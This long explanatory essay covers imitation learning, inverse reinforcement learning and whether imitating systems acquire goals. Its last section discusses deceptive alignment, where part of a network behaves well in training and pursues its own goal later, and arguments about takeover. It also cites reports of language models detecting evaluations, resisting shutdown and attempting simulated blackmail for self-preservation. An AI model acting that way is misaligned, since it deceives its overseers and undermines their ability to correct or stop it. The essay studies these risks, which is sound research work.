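The people who write example answers for chat models also know things that the models don't. An answer might mention where a little-known painter was born. If the model learned nothing about this painter in earlier training, it still gets the lowest loss by guessing confidently, because the example contains the writer's statement but not the knowledge behind it.

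Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, removed facts the model didn't know from 3,468 example answers. They asked the model five questions about each factual claim, twice each. A claim counted as known if the model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. Another model then deleted the unknown claims, about a fifth of the total, and wrote a refusal if too little remained.

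After training on these edited answers, the model wrote biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 56.2% of its claims, compared with 36.0% after ordinary training. But the model refused 252 requests instead of 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. The training had made the model more cautious without adding to its knowledge. A simpler method, which deleted claims to which the model assigned a low probability, raised the supported share to 45.1% with hardly any refusals and almost no loss of supported claims.

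This suggests that models copy the habit of answering whether or not they know the answer. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a different main cause for a related problem. They trained a model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new ones, a fall that did not occur when the new facts were left out.

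To test whether the copied habit of answering was to blame, the researchers invented facts about places, some with realistic names and others with random codes for names. If the habit were to blame, both kinds should have done about the same harm. The facts with realistic names made the model forget facts about real places, while even a million facts with random codes did almost no damage. New facts seem to have interfered with similar old ones inside the network.

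The two studies are compatible because they count different errors. Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions the model used to get right. Becker and colleagues also count claims about people the model never learned much about, where a habit of always answering could do much more harm.

### Predicting futures and comparing them

In the recordings, the guard opened only safe doors. The recordings would look the same if the building had no trap and the guard chose doors at random. Opening a door at random is harmless without a trap and disastrous half the time with one, but no number of recordings can show which kind of building it is, because none shows the guard opening the other door.

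Some recent robot systems use world-action models, which first predict what will happen next, for example as a short video of the gripper closing around a cup, and then work out which action goes with that future. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, concludes that with ideal training, this gives a robot no more control than behaviour cloning from the same recordings.

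Let h be everything the robot has observed so far, y a future and a an action. A world-action model that has learned the recordings perfectly chooses its action with probability

Σ_y p(y|h) × p(a|h, y) = p(a|h)

which is just how often the demonstrator took that action. Suppose a person guiding a robot passes a table on the left in 60% of runs and on the right in 40%. The model predicts a future on the left with probability 0.6, then steps left to match it. It ends up with the same 60 to 40 split, even if the left-hand route takes twice as long.

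Another kind of system predicts the result of each possible action, P(y|h, do(a)), scores the results and takes the best action. It would always pass on the right. If its predictions are correct and its search is exact, it outperforms both kinds of copy by the full gap between the demonstrator's performance and that of the best policy.

Yu's proof that the two copies are equivalent depends on several assumptions:

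- Both copies learn from the same recordings and have the same information when they act.
- The networks can represent the true probabilities, and training finds them exactly, as if it had unlimited data.
- The world-action model draws its future at random from its predictions. If it always took the likeliest future, it would always pass the table on the left.

To reproduce the demonstrator's whole runs, the copies must also have all the information the demonstrator acted on. The guard acted on some information that the copies lack.

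Yu then shows how much a learner can lose by relying on recordings alone. A demonstrator always takes action A, which earns ½. Action B earns 1 in one possible world and 0 in another, and the recordings are identical in both. A learner that takes B with probability p falls short of the best choice by (1 − p)/2 in the first world and by p/2 in the second, so whatever p is, it falls short by at least ¼ in one of them. Both copies never take B, so they fall short by ½ in the first world. A learner that has tried B once knows which world it is in and can make the best choice from then on. The calculation leaves out any harm done by the trial, such as a real robot crashing.

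If the recordings include every action worth considering, and no hidden fact influenced both the action and its result, an engineer can calculate the consequences of each action from a world-action model's probabilities. The robot would still have to use those predictions to choose between actions instead of reproducing the demonstrator's.

Yu reports no experiments, and the proof doesn't rule out practical advantages. With limited data, predicting futures may well help a network learn, especially from video. A world-action model that beats behaviour cloning in a test might therefore only be imitating the recorded behaviour more accurately. To check for this, Yu suggests having the system predict the results of several actions from the same starting point, then testing whether it performs better when it uses those predictions to choose an action.

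## Working out a goal from behaviour

A machine could work out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and pursue that, instead of repeating the demonstrator's actions. In the corridor, it would still reach the mug after somebody moved it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people often prefer to learn a reward function when the machine must outperform humans, work in new environments, or be understandable. A goal is also usually shorter to write down than a policy. "Get to the mug" covers every corridor, whereas a policy needs an entry for every square and every position of the mug.

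### Copying what somebody meant to do

Young children can work out a person's goal from their actions, at least in simple cases. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested 40 children aged 18 months with five specially made objects, including a dumbbell that came apart if somebody pulled hard on its ends and a box that buzzed if somebody pressed a recessed button with a stick. Ten children watched an adult complete each task three times. Ten others watched him try and fail three times, for example because his hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell. Another ten saw him handle the objects without attempting the tasks, and the last ten saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

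| What the children saw | Tasks the children completed |
|---|---|
| Completed tasks | 76% |
| Failed attempts | 80% |
| Handling only | 20% |
| No demonstration | 24% |

The children who had seen only failures did as well as those who had seen successes, and they didn't need trial and error. A network trained to repeat the adult's movements would have copied the slip of the hand and failed too.

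The slipping hand might simply have drawn the children's attention to the ends of the dumbbell. To check this, Meltzoff showed 30 more children a person failing to pull the dumbbell apart, and another 30 a machine with pincers making much the same movements. Of the children who had watched the person, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the machine. This suggests the movements alone don't explain the result, although the test used only one object and one rather odd machine.

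Children also copy actions that achieve nothing. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees*, compared 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary with 16 Scottish nursery children aged three and four. A person used a stick to get a reward out of a box. The person first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, and then into a hole in the front, which led to the reward. One box was opaque. The other was identical but transparent, so anyone could see that the top hole led nowhere. Half the chimpanzees and half the children started with each box. These are the median shares of stick insertions that went into the useless hole:

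| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees dropped the useless step when they could see it was useless. The children kept it, even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and had left the room.

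Horner and Whiten doubt that the children misunderstood the box, because in other experiments children of this age leave out irrelevant actions, for instance when the adult says "Oops" after them. They suggest that children pay more attention to actions than chimpanzees do, and may have thought that a step the adult repeated in every demonstration was intentional. If so, the children may have had a different goal from just getting the sticker, such as getting it in the proper way. The adult's actions are consistent with both goals. A machine that infers goals from behaviour also has to choose between goals that fit the same actions, but it lacks a child's assumptions about people.

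### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for the reward function, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In its basic form, the observer knows what each action leads to, watches a demonstrator who is assumed to act optimally, and looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to supply a reward function for a machine that has to do a particular job.

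Some reward function always fits the demonstrator's behaviour, but it may be useless. If every action in every situation earns zero, all policies earn the same total, so all of them are optimal, including the demonstrator's. A reward of zero everywhere therefore fits any behaviour, and a machine trained on it would have no basis for choosing one action over another.

Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the reward function under which the demonstrator beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A reward function that is zero everywhere gives a margin of zero, so any function that favours the demonstrator's actions beats it. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe two further restrictions. The method sets an upper limit on rewards, because multiplying every reward by a thousand also multiplies the margin by a thousand. It also subtracts a penalty for the total size of the rewards,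 which favours functions that are zero almost everywhere, such as one with a single reward at the mug.

These rules may produce a single answer, but it could be wrong, because a person's real goals need not be simple and their behaviour need not beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

### Matching what the demonstrator achieves

A good copy may not need the right reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

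R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

For a driver, the features φ might record collisions, lane changes and time spent on the road. The weights w measure how much the driver cares about each, and the observer doesn't know them. Adding up the rewards over a whole run gives

J(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + …

where μ₁(π) is the average total of feature 1 in a run under policy π, and so on. Suppose the driver's average trip takes ten minutes, with two lane changes and no collisions. A copy with the same averages earns the same reward as the driver, whatever the weights are.

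The method reaches these averages by alternating between guessing weights and training policies:

1. Find weights under which the demonstrator beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin.
2. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning, using those weights.
3. Repeat until the margin is close to zero.

At that point, some mixture of the trained policies nearly matches the driver's feature averages. The final weights may differ from the driver's, so the method can produce a good copy without finding the driver's goal. It also depends on somebody having listed the right features. If the driver brakes gently for a sleeping passenger and no feature measures braking, a copy can match every average but brake hard enough to wake the passenger.

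### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Demonstrators sometimes choose the worse action. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which allows for this by making better actions more likely instead of certain. The usual formula is

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / [exp(βQ(s,a₁)) + exp(βQ(s,a₂)) + …]

where the bottom line adds up all the available actions. Q(s,a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in situation s. It includes later rewards, so a step towards the mug can have a high Q even if the only reward comes on arrival. The number β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses actions with a higher Q. If β is close to zero, the choices are almost random, and if it is very large, the demonstrator nearly always takes the best action.

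*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two versions of this model. In one, called Boltzmann rationality, Q is calculated as if the demonstrator will act perfectly from the next step on. In the maximum-entropy version, the demonstrator also earns a bonus for unpredictable choices, so Q favours plans that leave room for mistakes. For example, somebody who might miss a connection could sensibly take a direct train even if a route with several connections is slightly faster.

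In the corridor, suppose a reward for reaching the mug makes Q higher by 2 for stepping right than for stepping left, on both square 3 and square 4. With β = 1, the probability of stepping right on each square is

e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88

and the probability of the whole walk is 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.78. With a reward of zero everywhere, left and right are equally likely, so the walk has a probability of 0.25. The recording therefore favours the mug reward over the zero reward by about 3.1 to 1. Ten such walks favour it by about 83,000 to 1, because a person who wanted nothing would be unlikely to keep going the same way.

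Observing more walks can't separate the size of the reward from β. The probabilities depend only on β multiplied by Q, so doubling the reward and halving β leaves them unchanged. Somebody who wants the mug badly but acts carelessly looks the same as somebody who wants it half as much and acts more carefully. This rarely matters, since doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

A more serious problem is that a reward for going right can also make Q higher by 2 on both squares. It then gives the walk the same probability as the mug reward, so repeating the walk can't distinguish the two rewards unless the mug is moved. With the mug on square 1, a step to the left has a probability of 0.88 under the mug reward and 0.12 under the reward for going right, so a single step to the left would favour the mug reward by 7.4 to 1.

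### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Researchers have worked out which other rewards stay tied. Many of their results assume that the demonstrator discounts the future, so that a reward t steps away counts for only γᵗ of its value, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. Take any reward R, give every situation a number Φ(s), and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

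where s′ is the next situation. Over a run, the extra terms cancel: the first step adds γΦ(s₁), the next takes it away again, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the run started and not on anything the demonstrator did. R and R′ therefore lead to the same behaviour. This change to the reward is known as potential shaping.

Conversely, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that if two rewards lead maximum-entropy demonstrators to the same behaviour in the same environment, the rewards differ only by such a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous situations and actions, such as the positions of a robot arm. It adds that the reward can take any value in situations the demonstrator never reaches.

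One of the tied rewards is especially uninformative. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the logarithm of the demonstrator's own policy, log π(a|s), to represent all the rewards that fit. With β = 1, the expected future rewards and bonuses for unpredictability cancel, so Q(s,a) is also log π(a|s), and the formula gives back the demonstrator's probabilities. In the corridor, this reward is −0.13 for a step to the right and −2.13 for a step to the left, which again differ by 2. It describes a demonstrator whose goal is to do what they usually do. Behaviour cloning already uses this reward as its score, so a learner that found it would learn nothing about the mug.

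Skalse and Abate find that for both versions of the model with β, this ambiguity is harmless if the machine works in the demonstrator's environment, because all the tied rewards rank policies in the same order there. It can do harm if the environment changes. Suppose that in the recordings, a step to the right always moves the person one square. A reward function that gives a million points for slipping and staying put fits these recordings perfectly, because nobody slipped. A machine with this reward would try to slip if it were moved to a polished floor.

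They prove that if the results of actions change in even one situation, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as their measure allows. The same is true if the machine uses a different discount factor. This is a problem because the main attraction of learning a goal was that it would carry over to new environments.

However, the proof concerns the worst case, and a method that prefers simple rewards would be unlikely to choose one that gives a million points for slipping. The recordings can't rule out that reward, so rejecting it requires an added assumption, such as the designer's preference for simplicity.

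Moving the mug suggests another remedy, watching the demonstrator in several environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that this can guarantee a reward that carries over to new environments, even if some ambiguity remains. The environments must differ enough that the effects of actions in one are not just a combination of their effects in the others.

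The problem also arises when the demonstrator is responding to another player. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks only a reward that leads to nearly the same best responses as the second player's exact reward. Even finding such a reward can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies.

### Goals and irrationality

So far the observer has known how the demonstrator's goal leads to behaviour, for example through the formula with β. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if the observer has to work this out too. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a "planner" that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases, forgetfulness and lack of foresight. The observer knows the person's policy π completely and looks for a pair with p(R) = π.

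Every possible reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π, because the planner could be one that returns π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any goal. Being cautious doesn't solve the problem either, because for any policy the machine might follow, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

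Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, which here means the pair that the shortest computer program can produce. But some absurd explanations are very short. In the corridor, they include these:

- The person wants nothing, and would walk the same way whatever the reward.
- The person never looks ahead, and wants only to take each step for its own sake.
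- The person hates every step, and always chooses the one they hate most.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of the person's policy and a few more lines of code. A sensible explanation must also contain enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than they are.

The same behaviour also fits an opposite explanation, in which the person wants to avoid the mug and plans as badly as possible. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes very little code, so this explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help tell the two apart, because they predict the same behaviour in every environment.

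Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of the planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as rational. Even without the conjecture, we can't use simplicity to choose between a goal and its opposite, because the mirror-image explanation is equally simple.

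The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but they would already need to know which explanation is sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. They conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. The children who watched a hand slip off a dumbbell may have relied on the assumption that a person who keeps trying isn't failing on purpose.

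Asking people what they want does not remove the need for an assumption, because speech is also behaviour. A planner that always picks the worst action would say the opposite of what it wants. The observer still has to make the very reasonable assumption that people who say they want the mug usually do.

The result therefore seems correct but fairly narrow. It rules out methods that use only behaviour and simplicity, while practical methods all assume something about the planner. One alternative is to learn the planner from data in a separate step. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, but Skalse and Abate report that the attempt met significant practical difficulties.

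### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Even a reasonable model of the demonstrator may lead to the wrong goal. The formula with β treats mistakes as independent accidents, but many human mistakes are habits. Suppose somebody prefers not to eat a biscuit in the evening, by a difference of 2 in Q, but eats one every evening out of habit. With β = 1, the model gives each lapse a probability of 0.12. After ten evenings, it gives odds of e²⁰ to 1, or about 485 million to 1, that the person prefers eating the biscuit by 2, rather than not eating it by 2. More evenings make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

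Skalse and Abate worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate. A wrong value of β is harmless, because it only rescales the inferred reward. The Boltzmann model also tolerates other errors, provided the demonstrator chooses the best action more often than any other in every situation. The best policies under the inferred reward are then also the best under the true one. The biscuit eater doesn't meet this condition. A model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no errors.

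None of these models is robust to even a slightly wrong discount factor, as potential shaping shows. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.98. The rewards R and R′ = R + 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) lead the demonstrator to behave the same way, so the observer infers the same goal from both. But with a discount factor of 0.98, the extra terms no longer cancel, and R′ gives an additional 0.01 × Φ(s′) at every step. If Φ is as large as a million in some situations, reaching them earns an extra 10,000 points, and R and R′ may favour completely different policies, so the inferred goal can't be right for both.

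This is again a worst case, because it requires a very large Φ. But the discount factor is easy to get wrong. Behavioural research suggests that people don't discount by a fixed factor, and some researchers have built models with more realistic discounting.

A slight mistake about the effects of actions can cause equally large errors. The observer may also be wrong about which actions were available. If the left end of the corridor was locked, walking right is weak evidence of wanting the mug. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues in which mistakes about the available choices were sometimes catastrophic.

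Experiments are somewhat more encouraging than the theorems. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues tested many models of human behaviour in 2021 and confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. They also found that making the model more accurate reduced the errors. That would make better models of human behaviour worth building, even though they can't guarantee an accurate reward.

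### Matching behaviour without finding a goal

Much of this matters less to somebody who only wants a good copy, because an inferred reward can be wrong and still help to train one. Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, takes advantage of this. It trains two networks in turn. One is the policy, which acts in the environment. The other, the discriminator, receives pairs of situation and action and estimates D, the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator instead of the policy. The policy then learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward such as

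reward = −log(1 − D(s,a))

so it earns more for behaviour that the discriminator can't tell from the demonstrator's.

Suppose an untrained policy steps left or right at random on square 3, and the discriminator receives equal numbers of examples from the policy and the demonstrator there. All the demonstrator's examples are steps to the right, and so are half of the policy's. The best estimate of D is then 1/(1 + ½), or ⅔, for a step to the right and 0 for a step to the left. The corresponding rewards are 1.10 and 0, so the policy learns to step right.

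GAIL resembles feature matching, except that the discriminator learns the differences, so nobody has to list the features. It can work with far fewer demonstrations than behaviour cloning. It also compares the situations the policy reaches with those the demonstrator reached, so the policy loses reward when it drifts off course. But the policy needs a lot of practice in the environment.

However, the discriminator doesn't end up with a usable goal. Once the policy always steps right, its examples look just like the demonstrator's, so D is ½ and the reward for stepping right is 0.69. If the policy matches the demonstrator everywhere, the reward is 0.69 for everything either does. Like the reward of zero, a constant reward is compatible with any behaviour. Neither has been on square 3 with the mug on the left, so the discriminator's output there depends on how it happens to generalise. Its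 outputs from earlier in training are no better as a goal, because they reflect how the policy differed from the demonstrator at the time.

In 2018 Justin Fu and colleagues proposed a version called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which builds the discriminator so that researchers can extract a reward from it. Their guarantee that this reward carries over to a new environment applies only when the true reward depends on the situation alone and actions change the situation in certain restricted ways.

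## Whether a system trained to imitate comes to have goals

Inferring a goal from behaviour is difficult even for methods designed to do it. But some researchers think a network could acquire a goal just by learning to imitate, while others say it never will.

People who discuss whether an imitator has goals don't always mean the same thing by "goal". An imitator may reproduce goal-directed behaviour, such as climbing over a box because people in the recordings did. It may also contain planning that helps it predict people, since a network that predicts a chess master's moves may have to work out which moves are good. Or it may pursue an outcome of its own, even in ways that the people it copies wouldn't.

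Suppose the mug is behind a locked door, and everyone in the recordings gives up at locked doors. A good imitator gives up too, however much planning it does internally, whereas a system that has its own goal of getting the mug tries to break in. Similarly, a network that predicts a beginner's chess moves has to output the beginner's blunders, even if part of the network has found a better move.

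### An argument that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes the system towards good imitation. They don't extend this argument to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider dangerous.

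Matthew Barnett replied to an earlier version of the paper, under a 2024 forum post by Vasco Grilo with the same title. He pointed out that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so the fact that it hasn't happened is little evidence of what people would do if they could. Grilo answered that most people lose interest in more wealth and power once they have enough. Barnett disagreed, saying he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would want ten trillion dollars without the broad consent of others. Geoffrey Miller added that some people actively want human extinction, so the danger depends on whom the system imitates.

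Barnett's objection seems right. The imitation loss is computed only on recorded situations, and no recording shows a person with that much power, so the imitator's behaviour would depend on how it generalised. He still agreed with the conclusion, but only because he doubted that imitation would produce such powerful systems, which is less reassuring than if they would have human-like motives.

Even if people's motives are safe to copy, an imitator might acquire different ones. Several writers have suggested how this could happen, and Cohen and Hutter reply to each of them.

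### A predictor that chooses what to think about

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky responded to proposals for a superintelligence that would only answer questions and so wouldn't need goals. He argued that it would need goals to decide how to think, because it would have to choose what information to gather and pick good answers out of a vast number of possible ones. People overlook this because somebody who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't notice wanting anything, even though they looked at a watch they had bought to tell the time.

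Cohen and Hutter extend the argument to imitators, which the essay doesn't discuss. Predicting people well may require decisions about where to direct attention, and those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources. The part of the network that directs attention might therefore try to gain that control.

Their reply concerns what this part of the network would "believe", meaning how it would estimate the effects of its choices:

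1. To pursue a goal, it needs a model of what its choices lead to.
2. If two models fit its past equally well, it is unlikely to use the much more complicated one.
3. In a simple model, its choices affect only the calculation now running, which ends when the network outputs a prediction.
4. In a more complicated model, its choices change the state of a computer on Earth and, through the hardware, other things in the world.
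5. Both models fit the past, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect outside until it finishes.
6. It will therefore use the simple model, and will have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

One objection is that a network that predicts people already needs a detailed model of the Earth, including its computers, so the complicated model requires nothing extra. Cohen and Hutter answer that a model of the Earth includes only what those computers actually do. To choose between actions, the network must also estimate what would follow from actions it doesn't take, and connecting those actions to a particular computer adds complexity.

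This reply depends on a strong preference for simple models and on a goal that ends with the current prediction. If part of the network aimed to make future predictions accurate too, it would need to model what happens after the calculation. But there is little reason to expect such an aim when training scores each prediction separately.

Yudkowsky also uses "goal" broadly, for any powerful search for a narrow target. Samuel's checkers program searched for high-scoring moves, but it only looked for ways to win by moving pieces. An imitator's need to direct its attention well therefore suggests that it does something like planning, but not that it pursues an outcome by any available means.

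### Planning without people's limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argued that a flexible network trained to imitate human decisions should learn something close to the process behind them, including the planning people do. It probably wouldn't learn that process exactly, and a small error might be dangerous. For example, a person may plan only a certain distance ahead, or be satisfied after getting enough of something. A network that learned to plan without these limits might seek power or resources, which help with almost any aim.

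Cohen and Hutter restate this as a claim about simplicity. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so the network may learn the first when the recorded actions happen to look optimal.

They reply that a network clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from optimal planning. Somebody may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but they don't first take over the world to make sure of finishing it. The network also has to account for all the recorded behaviour, and it is simpler to assume that people always act like people than to assume that they plan optimally in a few situations.

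This argument works well against the version about simplicity, but less well against Krueger's own example. In the two-step corridor, somebody who plans two steps ahead walks the same way as somebody who plans a thousand. The loss differs between them only if the training data includes situations where a long plan would work better and people don't follow one. Human writing describes plenty of people who procrastinate, settle for less or retire early, so a language model is trained on more evidence of human limits than a robot that learns from short tasks.

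Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters. He noted that mistakes in imitating people may be fairly harmless, and that designers could choose networks that are unlikely to learn planning.

### Planning inside a simulated person

In a January 2023 Twitter post, Yudkowsky argued that a system can't simulate a person doing maths, or working out how to reach a chosen outcome, unless part of it can do the same. Taken literally, the post claims only that part of the imitator can plan. The network that learned to copy a maze program's search is a simple example, since it could search new mazes too.

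Cohen and Hutter object to a further step, in which the planning part discovers that controlling humans would help it and then takes control. They reply, in part, that predicting people requires only the rather lazy planning that people do, and that nobody has shown that simulating a perfect planner would help.

They also argue that a plan does nothing until something carries it out. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects, and returns a series of actions. For example, a network predicting what somebody who wants to manufacture computers will do might work out which emails to send and which payments to make. This only changes numbers in the machine's memory, and no computers get built unless the emails and payments go out.

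Developers now connect language models to email accounts and other software, so an action the model predicts may be carried out. But the software acts on the network's final output, which imitation training pushes towards what the imitated person would do. A plan calculated by some part of the network matters only if it affects that output. If the imitation is accurate, the network carries out a harmful plan only when the person would have done so.

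### Good behaviour during training

*Risks from learned optimization in advanced machine learning systems*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019), introduced the idea of "deceptive alignment", in which part of a network has its own goal and models how training works. That part behaves well during training so that training won't change it, then pursues its goal once people start using the network. Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, so they construct a version about imitation. In their version, that part lets the network predict a person well during training, and afterwards outputs whatever serves its own goal.

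They first doubt that it would have the beliefs this plan requires. It would have to model itself as surviving each update to its weights and later affecting the outside world. Predicting a person requires neither, since each calculation ends with a prediction. A planning program doesn't even need to represent which part of the world it is.

Language models may be an exception, because they learn from text that includes descriptions of how language models work. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite evidence that models can detect when people are evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. This makes it harder to dismiss the required beliefs as unnatural. However, today's chat models have also been trained in other ways, and a model can recognise a test without containing a part that schemes to survive it.

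Cohen and Hutter's other reply is about how training changes the weights. Some part of the network has to predict what a person would do. The scheming part contributes only by letting that prediction through, and they remark that "a rock could do that." Training should therefore replace the scheming part with something that always lets the prediction through, or reuse its weights to predict better. The scheming part can't prevent this, because its only safe choice is to let the prediction through, which gives it no control over how the weights change.

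Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this depends on the network's architecture, and call it "not a knockdown argument". The same weights might both predict the person and control whether the network outputs that prediction. In that case, Cohen and Hutter expect the scheming to fade with disuse. They compare this to a network that learns to recognise objects in pictures and artists in recordings. If training continues with pictures alone, the weights adapt to pictures and the network gets worse at recognising artists.

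If changing a weight slightly would make no difference to the output during training, its gradient is zero and the loss doesn't cause it to change. An inactive part of the network could therefore survive training, unless the training method also shrinks unused weights, as many do. But this doesn't explain why imitation training would create a scheming part in the first place.

Hubinger later co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which acknowledges that imitating safe people would have many of the same safety benefits as predicting them. Its main objection to imitation is that an imitator may not become more capable than the people it copies.

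### Sutton's complaint that imitators have no goals

Richard Sutton, who developed the temporal-difference learning that TD-Gammon used, also thinks that imitators have no goals of their own, but he considers this a defect. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that language models mimic people who have a model of the world, without having one themselves. He considers having a goal the essence of intelligence. He argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so a model can't find out during use whether it has said the right thing.

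Patel suggested that next-token prediction was the goal. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because a system that only predicts incoming tokens has no effect on them or on the world. This is true during training on existing text, but when somebody uses the model, its tokens affect what it writes next and may affect the reader.

Patel then mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof, and are "in some way given that goal". He thought the physical world was different because a system there has to learn the consequences of its actions. His complaint therefore applies most clearly to models that have only learned to imitate. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports a milder-sounding view, that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence.

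Patel returned to the subject in an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast called *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He described imitation learning as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each run lasts one token. Some simple calculus supports the comparison. Suppose a model earns 1 if its token matches the recorded one and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is p, the probability it gives to the recorded token. Reinforcement learning raises p, while imitation learning raises log p, and

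∇p = p × ∇log p

so for that token both methods push the weights in the same direction. But the reward depends only on matching the record and ends with the token. The comparison therefore doesn't show that imitation gives a model a goal that lasts any longer.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* offers a more general reply. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but somebody doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk may use his evolved brain to choose celibacy. According to the essay, people's brains also learn largely by predicting what they will sense next. In both cases, we can't infer what the resulting system does internally from the training objective alone.

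The essay's main example is research into how the language model Claude predicts line breaks, for which it has to track how far along the line it is. The model represents this distance as a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions and compares it with other quantities by rotating the curve, a method nobody could have guessed from the training objective.

This shows that a system trained to predict tokens can do other things too. It doesn't show that language models have goals, because the same reasoning prevents us from inferring a goal from the training objective. Tracking the length of a line is a calculation that helps with prediction. It suggests that planning could also develop inside an imitator, but not that the imitator would pursue anything for itself.

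### Tests for goals

Robots trained by imitation often fail much easier tests than finding another way to reach a goal when their usual way is blocked. One robot, for example, reached for a bottle that was no longer there.

The behaviour of some language models looks more goal-directed. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in which some leading models resisted being shut down when their tasks were incomplete, which comes close to pursuing an outcome by other means. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 report on simulated blackmail and self-preservation in Claude 4.

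It is hard to tell how much of this comes from imitation. Bengio and colleagues think that learning to imitate human writing "plausibly leads to imitating human drives" such as self-preservation. If so, a model that resists shutdown may be reproducing what people do, or what machines do in stories. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have taught it to finish tasks despite obstacles. Bengio and colleagues also blame training that rewards a model for people's reactions to its answers, because this favours answers that steer people. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would help separate these explanations.

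One proposal is to train a system only to make honest predictions, without letting the effects of its answers influence its later training. It could predict that a person would lie or seek power, but nothing in its training would favour predictions that bring about a particular outcome. The system would keep the planning that helps it predict people without having a goal of its own.

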